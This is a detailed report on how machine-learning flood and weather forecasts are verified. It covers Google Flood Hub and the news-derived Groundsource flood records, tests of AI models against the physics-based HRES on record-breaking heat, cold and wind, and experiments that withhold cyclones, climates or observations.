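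Flood Hub's river forecasts now cover more than 2 billion people in 150 countries, up from 80 countries in the 2024 paper. Google has released the model's code so that national services can run it themselves, as Nearing and Cohen explain in *The next chapter in flood resilience*. On the Flood Hub website, Google describes flood conditions as approximate and tells users to check official sources.

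An independent test in Mali found less difference between GloFAS and Google Flood Hub than the global study did. Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub*, compared both systems with the method the Mali Red Cross uses to decide when to act before a flood. That method uses upstream water levels and gives less than four days' notice. GloFAS and Flood Hub had similar skill in frequently flooded areas, and both could probably give more notice. The researchers checked forecasts against river measurements and against damage records from government, aid agencies and newspapers, but the quality of the damage records limited their conclusions.

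Aid organisations already use the forecasts to release money. *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that the charity GiveDirectly sent cash to 3,250 people in Kogi State, Nigeria, between 29 August and 6 October 2024, before the flood peaked on 21 October. Residents also monitored water levels and helped identify flood patterns, so the case doesn't show what the forecast alone contributed. One successful season also can't show how often the same trigger would release money when no flood follows.

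### Satellite maps and local reports

Where no gauge exists, a satellite image can show whether land was under water. But cloud blocks a camera's view, and a satellite may pass after the water has drained. Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen (2026) note in *Introducing Groundsource* that satellite archives therefore tend to contain only large, long-lasting floods. Radar works through cloud but has trouble detecting water among buildings or under trees.

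Satellite images can also arrive too late. Citizen Digital, a Kenyan news site, reported that Flood Hub may need several days to get a usable image and stops showing a flood map when the image is more than 72 hours old. At the time of the report, Flood Hub had no flood map for Kenya. Counting a missing map as dry land would distort the scores in the same way missing rain gauges do.

Local people can report floods that satellites miss, but they may be more likely to report a flood that was forecast. Suppose a river floods ten times and the model predicts six. After each warning, residents watch the river, and they report all six floods. They report only two of the four floods that came without warning, because the others happened at night or cut off the telephone network. The measured hit rate is 75% (six of eight), but the true rate is 60%. Having someone read a marked post at the same hour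 every day would remove much of this bias, although floods in places where nobody lives would still go unrecorded.

### Flood records from the news

Flash floods in cities often happen far from any river gauge. To build a record of them, Google used its Gemini language model to extract information about floods from news reports in 80 languages. Gemini separates reports of actual floods from articles about warnings or policy, works out dates from phrases such as "last Tuesday", and identifies the streets or districts affected. Software then matches these places to areas on a map. The dataset, Groundsource, contains 2.6 million flood records dating back to 2000.

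When Zlydenko and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 60% of the records had both the right place and the right time. They judged 82% accurate enough to be useful, for example because the record named the right district or was within a day of the flood's reported peak. Groundsource included 85 to 100% of the severe floods from 2020 to 2026 listed in the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), a UN and European Commission database. Severe floods are the most likely to reach the news, so this match is weak evidence of how well Groundsource covers smaller ones.

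Floods that received less news coverage are more likely to be missing. The developers' conference abstract, *Groundsource* (2026), acknowledges that the records are biased towards recent years, populated areas and places with more media coverage. In *Dissecting Groundsource* (2026), a blogger writing as rdjarbeng found that 4.2% of the records were in Africa and 22.3% in Europe. About 65% of the records date from 2020 or later, so a rising count doesn't necessarily mean more floods. Individual records are hard to check because the file contains no links to the original articles and no measure of severity.

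Other disaster records have similar gaps. *Retrieving Floods without Floodlights* (2026) notes that databases such as EM-DAT favour large, well-documented disasters and wealthier regions. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) points out that the Dartmouth Flood Observatory's archive, another common reference, relies on news coverage, which is heavier in some countries than in others. These sources may therefore agree only because they all miss the same floods.

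Google trained an urban flash flood model on Groundsource and added its forecasts to Flood Hub in March 2026. The model predicts whether a flash flood is likely within 24 hours in areas about 20 kilometres wide with more than 100 people per square kilometre. In *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) measured false alarms against Groundsource, which covers floods of every size that reached the news, but measured hits against GDACS, which covers severe disasters. The hit rate and false alarm ratio therefore describe different sets of floods and shouldn't be combined in one two-by-two table.

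Zlydenko and Cohen report that precision and recall in much of South America and Southeast Asia match those in the richest countries. For comparison, they estimated that US flash flood warnings, converted to the same areas and 24-hour periods, had a hit rate of 22% and a false alarm ratio of 56%. They checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods. They left out the hit rate for countries with fewer than ten floods in GDACS, including many African countries.

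### How missing reports distort the scores

Suppose a city and a rural district each have 100 floods, 20 large and 80 small. In each place, the model predicts 16 of the large floods and 40 of the small ones, and gives 44 false alarms. Newspapers report all the large floods and 60 of the small ones in the city, but only 10 large and 10 small floods in the rural district. Among floods of the same size in the same place, reporters are equally likely to cover those the model predicted and those it missed.

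| | True figures, both places | City, from news | Rural district, from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Hits | 56 | 46 | 13 |
| Hit rate | 56% | 58% | 65% |
| False alarm ratio | 44% | 54% | 87% |

The forecasts are equally good in both places, but in the rural district they appear to catch more floods and give far more false alarms. The measured hit rate is too high because large floods, which the model predicts better, make up half of the rural news record but only a fifth of the floods that occurred. A service that trusted the measured false alarm ratio might raise its warning threshold in the rural district and miss more floods.

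Training a model on the same news reports used to test it can hide the effect of unreported floods. If the news reports only a fifth of rural floods, the model can learn to give a 10% chance of flooding when the true chance is 50%. Its probabilities would look perfectly calibrated against the news, but a service that warns at 20% would not issue a warning. Google's flash flood model uses urban density as an input, so it could learn differences in reporting along with real differences in flood risk.

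Checking a sample of alerts by hand, as Google did, can correct the false alarm ratio but can't find floods that came without an alert. To find those, a weather service would also have to ask people in randomly chosen districts about days without alerts.

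## Tests on record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Machine learning models may fail when the weather is more extreme than anything in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the first global test of this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, and found HRES more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Later work partly supports the wind result. The temperature result depends on which data are used as ground truth. Newer machine learning ensembles have generally done better than the physics-based ensemble.

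### What counted as a record

Zhang and colleagues set a separate record for each grid cell and calendar month:

heat record = highest ERA5 temperature in that cell and month, 1979–2017

The researchers used four ERA5 values a day over 39 years, so a June record is the highest of 39 × 30 × 4 = 4,680 temperatures. Cold records are the lowest temperatures, and wind records are the highest wind speeds. The 39-year period matches the training data of almost all the models. Any later value beyond the record counted as record-breaking. The researchers did not update the record after each event, because a trained model doesn't learn from later weather.

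In 2020, the second of two test years, ERA5 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands. Even so, only about one in 1,100 of the cases tested was a heat record. The main test used midnight and noon in universal time, so it missed the afternoon heat in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia and found few or no records there. A second test at 6 am and 6 pm added records in those regions and gave the same ranking. The study left out rain because ERA5's rainfall is too unreliable.

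A record of this kind isn't always new to the model, because a temperature can break the June record and still be ordinary for July. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also point out that a model trained on the whole globe may have learned from similar weather elsewhere.

### Errors on all days and on record days

For all land temperatures in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower root mean square error than HRES at most lead times up to ten days, while Pangu-Weather did not. For wind, all three had lower errors than HRES at nearly every lead time. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and smaller beyond day five. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018, in different seasons and climate zones, and when they kept only the largest record in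 each grid cell and month.

The machine learning models' errors also grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. In two-day forecasts, this increase was almost linear and came mostly from bias, with forecasts too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and HRES only slightly underestimated heat and wind records broken by large margins.

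Tandon (2026) reported in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

### Averaging and extrapolation

Zhang and colleagues discuss two possible causes. The first is training on squared error, which rewards a model for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39 °C, so the model predicts no record even though the chance of one is 50%. Uncertainty grows with lead time, and forecasts of records should therefore become rarer. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted them for 2020 on a coarser grid:

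| Forecast | Heat records forecast 2, 5 and 10 days ahead | Wind records forecast 2, 5 and 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 5,489; 5,219; 4,874 | 4,438; 4,533; 4,681 |
| GraphCast | 3,888; 2,604; 1,966 | 1,210; 810; 681 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4,728; 3,732; 4,100 | 1,344; 1,369; 1,452 |
| FuXi | 4,616; 4,143; 1,158 | 1,096; 795; 38 |

On this grid, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records and 2,676 wind records. GraphCast and FuXi fit the explanation well, since they forecast far fewer records at longer lead times. Pangu-Weather's forecasts of records did not become much rarer as lead time increased.

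The second possible cause is poor extrapolation. A neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still give arbitrary results outside the range of that data, because nothing in training determines its output there. By contrast, the equations in a physics-based model apply at 45 °C just as they do at 40 °C. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the steady growth in error reflects a soft cap on machine learning forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data.

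An ensemble can avoid the averaging problem because some members can forecast 36 °C and others 42 °C, but it would still extrapolate poorly if its training data contained no similar events. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected machine learning ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking events.

One of their results suggests that extrapolation isn't the whole explanation. They also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had adjusted using ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2021. This version's training data therefore included the 2020 records used in the test, but HRES still forecast those events better. Averaging could explain this, as could the small share of such events in the training data.

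### Less extreme weather and two disasters

Earlier results were more mixed. In *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, Olivetti and Messori (2024) compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES on the most extreme 5% and 1% of temperatures and winds in 2020. GraphCast was significantly better than HRES on the hottest, coldest and windiest 5% worldwide at most lead times. Pangu-Weather was better than HRES for heat one to three days ahead but worse for heat and wind at longer lead times.

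The machine learning models did best in the tropics, where GraphCast outperformed HRES for heat, cold and wind at every lead time tested. HRES was better for extreme heat in North America and East Asia. Five days ahead, both machine learning models made North America's highest temperatures about 2 °C too low. The hottest 5% of values in a whole region come mostly from places that are always hot, so these regional results are weak evidence of how well the models forecast locally unusual heat. When Olivetti and Messori instead took the most extreme 5% at each grid point, they had only 36 cases per point and found few significant differences.

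Olivetti and Messori found that the machine learning models did relatively better at short lead times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. This is probably because Olivetti and Messori scored every model against ERA5, while Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis. The difference between those datasets affects the scores most in the first days, when forecast errors are small.

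In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America reached 49.6 °C, broke Canada's national record by 4.6 °C and killed more than 1,400 people. In *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) found that HRES had smaller errors at the peak than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet for forecasts up to six and a half days ahead. In the more ordinary summer of 2022, the machine learning models did better than HRES at those lead times. For forecasts more than a week ahead, the machine learning models' errors at the heatwave's peak reached three times their 2022 levels or more, while HRES's errors reached up to twice their 2022 levels.

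A newer machine learning model did better on the same heatwave. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that the single-forecast version of ECMWF's AIFS predicted the heatwave's highest temperature better than HRES did at all lead times. None of the three machine learning models tested outperformed HRES on night-time temperatures, which affect the death toll because people need cooler nights to recover.

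In February 2021, a winter storm cut power and water supplies in Texas. Pasche and colleagues examined forecasts of wind chill, which combines temperature and wind speed, for the city of College Station. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had much smaller errors than HRES, though every model had trouble with the coldest period. FourCastNet's forecasts were sometimes wrong by more than 40 °C at long lead times.

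Two events are too few to show which kind of model is better, and the choice of events may also bias the comparison. Pasche and colleagues note that a disaster may do more damage because the official forecast was poor. A sample of the most damaging events could therefore contain too many of HRES's failures.

### Forecasts of records that did not occur

Scoring models only on observed records raises the forecaster's dilemma, because a model that predicts too many records can score well. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues published errors for all days, which showed no sign that HRES was exaggerating extremes in general. They also shifted each forecast up or down by varying amounts and counted hits and false alarms. At the same hit rate, HRES had fewer false alarms per correct forecast.

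Another check covered only the cases in which both HRES and the adjusted GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors. Selecting cases this way removes the bias from choosing them by outcome, but it leaves out every record that only one model predicted.

Van Velthoven and colleagues show that the growing errors can arise from the choice of cases alone, a problem these checks don't resolve. Suppose the old record is 40 °C, and on many days the true distribution of possible temperatures is normal, with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The ideal forecast of the mean is then always 38 °C.

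| Cases kept | Average temperature in those cases | Error of the ideal average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| Record broken | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C too low |
| Record broken by more than 2 °C | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C too low |
| Record broken by more than 4 °C | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C too low |

The error grows almost linearly even though the forecast is neither capped nor faulty, so the pattern Zhang and colleagues found is weak evidence of poor extrapolation.

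However, this effect doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES's forecasts were random draws from the possible temperatures, they would also average 38 °C on those days and fall short of the records by the same amount. HRES must have had another advantage, and part of it probably came from the ground truth.

### A different ground truth reverses the temperature result

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues chose the records from ERA5. As in WeatherBench 2, they then scored the machine learning models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. But some of the highest values in ERA5 are partly due to errors. The machine learning models had to match those values, while HRES had to match an analysis that Zhang and colleagues found slightly less extreme in the same cases.

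Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on the coarse WeatherBench 2 grid, using the same reference for every model. The table gives the root mean square errors of two-day forecasts in °C, and the heat records are those in ERA5.

| Forecast | All days, against ERA5 | All days, against operational analysis | Heat records, against ERA5 | Heat records, against operational analysis |
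|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.60 | 0.96 | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 0.98 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

With mixed references, as in the original study, HRES has an error of 0.87 °C and GraphCast 1.42 °C. HRES has the largest error on heat records when ERA5 is the only reference, and the smallest when the operational analysis is. The same reversal occurs for cold records and across all days, so it isn't specific to extremes.

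Zhang and colleagues had also tested the forecasts against a single reference, the operational analysis, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from it. HRES still performed better, but the analysis comes from the same forecasting system as HRES, so it is no more neutral a reference for HRES than ERA5 is for the models trained on it.

HRES's advantage on wind is more robust. In the repeat test, it had the smallest errors on observed wind records with every combination of references. In two-day forecasts checked against ERA5, it caught 43% of wind records, while the machine learning models caught 22 to 24%. But its false alarm ratio was 75%, compared with 30 to 50% for the machine learning models. If preparing for a storm costs little, a warning service might prefer HRES's higher hit rate, though it could also raise a machine learning model's hit rate by lowering the warning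 threshold.

### The same test on ensembles

The three models in the original study make single forecasts, and Olivetti told Tandon that they belong to an "older generation". Zhang and colleagues wrote in slides from May 2026 that an evaluation of machine learning ensembles was under way. Two other groups published tests of such ensembles in October.

Wessel and colleagues argue that the original comparison was between different kinds of forecast, because HRES predicts one possible state of the weather while a model trained on squared error predicts an average. They compared ensembles instead, using 2022 forecasts and the same 1979–2017 baseline. In forecasts three days ahead, measured against the operational analysis, WeatherNext 2 predicted heat records about as often as they occurred. Records occurred 48% more often than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted. In London on 19 July 2022,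 the temperature was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted 12 hours earlier, while the machine learning ensembles assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

These results would have been impossible if the forecasts had a hard cap near past extremes. However, the test doesn't fully isolate unprecedented weather. WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, which may include precedents for some of the 2022 records from the four years after the baseline.

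Van Velthoven and colleagues closed that gap by using records from 1979 to 2021. They tested WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, a small version of GenCast and a newer model called U-Cast. Their main score was the threshold-weighted CRPS, with the local record as the threshold. Against ERA5, the four models had these advantages over the physics-based ensemble:

| Record | Reduction in score, 2 days ahead | Reduction in score, 10 days ahead |
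|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18 to 34% | 2 to 10% |
| Cold | 34 to 41% | 9 to 17% |

For wind forecasts two days ahead, three of the models scored 16 to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but the small GenCast scored 29% worse.

About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on record heat two days ahead came from giving records a lower probability on days when none occurred. When a record did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are useful to a warning service, but they don't show that it will get better forecasts of the heatwave itself.

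The advantage on heat seemed larger for records broken by a wide margin, at 55 to 62% for temperatures more than two standard deviations above the old record. Only 28 cases in the year were that extreme, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times too often, which made it easy to outperform.

The choice of ground truth also affected these results. When scored against the operational analysis, the three models that start from ERA5 were generally worse than the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold for heat, though their results mostly improved for larger records. WeatherNext 2, which starts from the operational analysis, had a 31% lower CRPS than the physics-based ensemble in two-day forecasts across all temperatures.

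By early December 2026, no comparable test of WeatherNext 3 or the AIFS ensemble had appeared. The existing results show that machine learning ensembles can forecast record-breaking weather, but these results come from a single year and may not hold for either model.

Weather services may also be able to improve the physics-based ensemble cheaply. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, which reduced the share of heat records that exceeded every member's forecast to 9–16%, about the same as the machine learning ensembles. However, the corrected ensemble predicted records too often and still scored worse overall on extremes. Over Africa, the correction improved its score for records by only 2 to 3%.

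### Local records that the reanalysis misses

All these tests define records using ERA5, except for Wessel and colleagues' check against weather stations. A constant error in ERA5 has little effect on which events count as records. Suppose ERA5 is always 3 °C too cool in a valley where the old record is 41 °C and the temperature now reaches 43 °C. In ERA5, the old record is 38 °C and the new temperature is 40 °C, which still breaks the record by 2 °C. But a model that reproduces ERA5 will forecast 40 °C, so a service that issues heat warnings at 42 °C won't issue one.

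An error that changes over time is worse. Suppose the valley's only station closed in 1995, and ERA5 was accurate before then but has been 3 °C too cool since. ERA5 shows the old record of 41 °C correctly but shows a new high of 43 °C as 40 °C. The test therefore misses the new record, gives a perfect score to a model that forecasts 40 °C, and counts a correct forecast of 43 °C as a false alarm.

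The operational analysis is cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics, so the two datasets disagree about major heatwaves in South Asia. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan stands out in ERA5 but is weak in the operational analysis. A model that predicted record heat there could therefore be right or wrong depending on which dataset is used to check it.

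Pasche and colleagues studied a heatwave in South Asia in April 2023, when high humidity made it harder for people to cool down by sweating. None of the three machine learning models predicted humidity near the ground, so the researchers used humidity at a standard pressure level slightly higher up. With this substitute, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather underestimated the danger over Bangladesh more than HRES did. Humidity near the ground also differed so much between ERA5 and the operational analysis that the true size of the errors was unclear.

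Station readings can help resolve such disagreements where the records are long enough. For each month and hour, Wessel and colleagues required at least 400 valid readings from at least 20 years. They also dropped stations more than 30 kilometres from the nearest land grid cell, which removed some on coasts and islands. They found that machine learning ensembles also outperform the physics-based one at stations, but these exclusions make the finding least informative for small Pacific islands and places with short records.

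A weather service with long records could run the test at its own stations, but collecting enough cases would take years. In a stable climate, a given month's highest temperature has a 1 in 40 chance of beating those of the previous 39 years, so one station would have a monthly heat record about 0.3 times a year. Warming has made hot records several times more frequent, but a country with ten stations would still collect only a small sample each year, with many of the records from the same heatwaves. Including less extreme heat, such as the hottest 1% of days at each station, would provide more cases, but the test would no longer measure how well the models forecast unprecedented weather.

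## Experiments that withhold storms, climates or observations

When a machine learning model underestimates a record-breaking storm, comparing its forecasts with past weather rarely shows why. The training data may have contained no similar storm, the forecast may have started from a poor estimate of the atmosphere, or the data used to check the forecast may be wrong. Weather services in data-sparse regions often face all three problems at once. Controlled experiments change one of these factors and keep the others fixed. Researchers have removed strong storms from the training data, run models in climates unlike the one they were trained on, and withheld observations used to start the forecast.

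### Training without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on weaker tropical cyclones can forecast the strongest ones. They used FourCastNet, which takes relatively little computing power to train. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 every moment with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This excluded a quarter of the data, including cyclones of roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-category hurricane scale.

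For a control version, the researchers removed the same amount of data but kept all the strong cyclones. For two other versions, they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of each version, and five of a version with all the data, from different random starting coefficients. They tested the 25 models on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly Category 5.

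FourCastNet could not forecast strong cyclones when they were left out of its training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then strengthening slowly, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Results across the 20 storms were similar. When a forecast started after a storm had already passed 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken. The control version, which was also trained on less data, did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

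The failure did not show up in average scores. The full, control and no-strong-cyclone versions had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They also predicted cyclone tracks about equally well, because tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. A weather service that used these scores to choose a version could have picked the one that forecasts a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 is coming.

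### Why strong storms in another ocean helped

Removing strong cyclones from a single basin harmed the forecasts much less than removing them everywhere. The version trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted strengthening for all 13 storms tested there, and for 3 of them it did as well as the version trained on all the data. The version trained without strong North Atlantic storms did far better in that basin than the version trained without strong cyclones from any basin.

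Sun and colleagues attribute this to shared physics. Tropical cyclones in both oceans draw their energy from the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, so their pressure, wind and humidity change together in similar ways. The version trained without strong tropical cyclones was not helped by the many winter storms outside the tropics in its training data, although their pressures were just as low. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their winds follow a different pattern.

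The result is encouraging for a Pacific island state with few strong cyclones in its own record, because a model may learn to forecast them from storms elsewhere. But the experiment removed only the strong storms, so the model still trained on everything else in the basin, and each forecast started from an ERA5 state that contained the cyclone. Where observations are sparse, the starting state may put the storm in the wrong place or make it too weak. ERA5 also underestimates the intensity of cyclones, so a forecast that matches it exactly can still be too weak.

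The researchers also checked a basic physical relationship. Above the layer of air that the surface slows down, the pressure force towards a cyclone's centre roughly balances the outward forces on the circling wind:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance, but FourCastNet's storms did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The version trained on all the data satisfied it no better than the version that failed on strong cyclones. Making a model satisfy the balance may therefore not help it forecast storms stronger than those in its training data.

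Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share FourCastNet's limitation because they learn in a similar way, but retraining them to test this was too expensive. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than globally. However, their cyclone intensities remained close to those in ERA5, even though their developers had adjusted them with ECMWF's operational data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose training data also included a dedicated cyclone database and which predicts intensity better than a specialised regional model. Better records of strong storms can therefore correct a model's intensities, but none of these results shows how well a model forecasts a storm stronger than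 any in its training data.

### A rainstorm with no local precedent

A storm flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest value there in the data used to train GraphCast and AIFS was 33 millimetres, yet both models predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the models had extrapolated from lighter rain in Dubai or learned from heavier rain in similar storms elsewhere, which they call translocation.

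Retraining GraphCast from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers continued its training on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 millimetres in 12 hours for storms of the same type outside the Dubai area, and left Dubai's own record unchanged. The adjusted model still predicted the winds and pressure pattern of the 2024 storm correctly, and its global scores hardly changed. But its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres.

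This is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for one place depends on rainfall in other places. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because it learned from the altered data that storms of this type never bring more than 30 millimetres. In a separate test of its limits, the researchers used the five heaviest rainstorms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, which brought more than 90 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. A precedent somewhere in the world therefore does not guarantee a good forecast. Smoothing probably contributed to the low peaks, since both GraphCast and FuXi lost much of the small-scale detail in rainfall.

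Sun and colleagues suggest that translocation could be valuable in Africa, where rainfall records are sparse, and call for systematic tests. Those tests would need to check forecasts against rain gauges. The Dubai experiment used ERA5 as both training data and ground truth, so a model could carry ERA5's errors from one region to another and still score well.

### Forecasts in cooler and warmer climates

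Climate change creates a similar problem for every model trained on the past. Rackow and colleagues (2024) ran machine learning weather models in climates cooler and warmer than today's, and Sun and colleagues cite this work as evidence that short-term skill is relatively robust to climate change. One likely reason is that a forecast for the next few days starts from a state that already includes the extra warmth, so the model only has to predict how the weather changes from there.

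Landsberg and Barnes (2025) nevertheless found a bias towards past temperatures. The two findings are compatible, because a forecast can predict correctly which days will be hottest and still be too cool on all of them. Suppose a service issues heat warnings at 42 °C, and ten days in a season reach that temperature, six of them staying below 43 °C. A forecast that is always 1 °C too cool ranks the days perfectly but triggers warnings on only four of the ten.

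Post-processing can remove such a bias where there are local readings, but a service would have to update the correction regularly because the gap between the training climate and the present one widens as the world warms. The number of missed warnings also depends on how many hot days fall just above the threshold, so the same 1 °C bias can cause many more missed warnings in one district than in another.

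### How a denial experiment works

A denial experiment measures the value of observations by forecasting without them. In the conventional form, a forecasting centre reruns its system over several past months, once with all observations and once without, for example, the weather balloons in one region. The value of the balloons is the difference in forecast error:

value = error without the observations − error with them

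The reruns have to cover a long period partly because each analysis builds on an earlier forecast. If balloon observations are missing on Monday, the forecast that Tuesday's analysis starts from is worse too, and the errors can accumulate.

The result depends heavily on what other observations remain. In the earlier example, the background had a typical error of 2 °C and each station 1 °C. With n stations that measure the same temperature and make independent errors, the typical error of the analysis is

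1 / √(1/2² + n/1²)

| Stations | Typical error of the analysis |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 °C |
| 5 | 0.44 °C |
| 1 | 0.89 °C |
| 0 | 2.00 °C |

Losing five of ten stations adds 0.12 °C to the error, while losing the only station adds 1.11 °C. An experiment that withholds stations from a dense network therefore provides little evidence about the value of a lone station in Chad.

With machine learning models, it also matters whether the observations were withheld from training or only from the forecast. Removing them only from the forecast shows how a trained model copes with an unexpected loss. If they are also left out of training, the experiment shows how well a model could learn to manage without them, which is closer to the situation of a country that has never had the instruments.

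### Systems that forecast directly from observations

Most machine learning models start from an analysis, so withholding observations tests ECMWF's data assimilation as much as the model. Some newer systems take in observations directly. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (2024), from ECMWF, argued that models trained on reanalysis have an "unknown and unquantified dependence" on the physics-based models they compete with. It proposed training a network to predict later observations from earlier ones, without reanalysis.

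ECMWF's version of this idea is AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction). According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the model processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows. The first part of the network turns the observations into an internal description of the atmosphere, the middle part moves that description forward in time, and the last part converts it into predictions of what instruments will measure. The inputs include satellite soundings and data from weather stations, buoys, ships, balloons and aircraft, but so far they are only a limited subset of the observations ECMWF receives. A prototype now runs daily at resolutions of about 100 and 30 kilometres and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations.

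Other systems have removed less of the physics-based chain, or cover less of the world:

| System | Starts from | Learned to match | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-DOP | 30 hours of observations | Later observations | Global |
| Aardvark | Recent observations | ERA5 and station readings | Global, on a coarse grid of 1.5° |
| FuXiWeather2 | Observations and its own previous forecast | ERA5 and direct measurements | Global, on a grid of 0.25° |
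| ObsCast | 6 hours of observations | Its own analysis, which learned from station readings | United States and Europe, up to 18 hours ahead |

Aardvark and FuXiWeather2 can run without a physics-based model, but they can still inherit errors from ERA5 through training. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), who developed FuXiWeather2, warn that systems without a background forecast have difficulty staying accurate where observations are sparse. A background carries information from well-observed areas into poorly observed ones as the weather moves. FuXiWeather2 therefore uses its own six-hour forecast as the background, and AI-DOP may gain some of the same benefit by processing 30 hours of observations.

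### Withholding half of the American stations

*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a forecasting system from Microsoft and two British research institutions. One network learns to fill a 5-kilometre grid from satellite images, radar and surrounding stations, using station readings as the correct answers. A second learns to forecast those grids. Over the United States, ObsCast generally had smaller errors than the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), the US weather agency's physics-based model for short-range forecasts, although HRRR was slightly better at forecasting temperature at stations more than 14 hours ahead.

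To simulate outages, Zhao and colleagues withheld a random 30% or 50% of station readings from the trained ObsCast model. Its errors were almost unchanged with 30% missing and rose slightly with 50% missing, by much less than its lead over HRRR. The researchers conclude that the system can tolerate the gaps and delays common in real networks.

That conclusion is reasonable for the United States, where more than 16,000 stations report temperature. With half of them removed, the country would still have roughly one station per 1,000 square kilometres. Chad would need nearly 1,300 stations to match that. Random withholding also leaves another station near almost every withheld one, whereas real gaps often cover a whole country.

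The test also left all the other inputs in place, including radar, satellites and weather balloons. Radar is scarce in tropical Africa, so a service there could not count on it to make up for missing stations. The model had also trained on the full network, but a country with few stations has little data for training such a model.

This test scored the forecasts against ObsCast's own analysis, so errors in that analysis could hide some of the damage. It would have been more convincing to score the forecasts at the roughly 800 American stations that the researchers had kept out of training, as they did in their main comparison.

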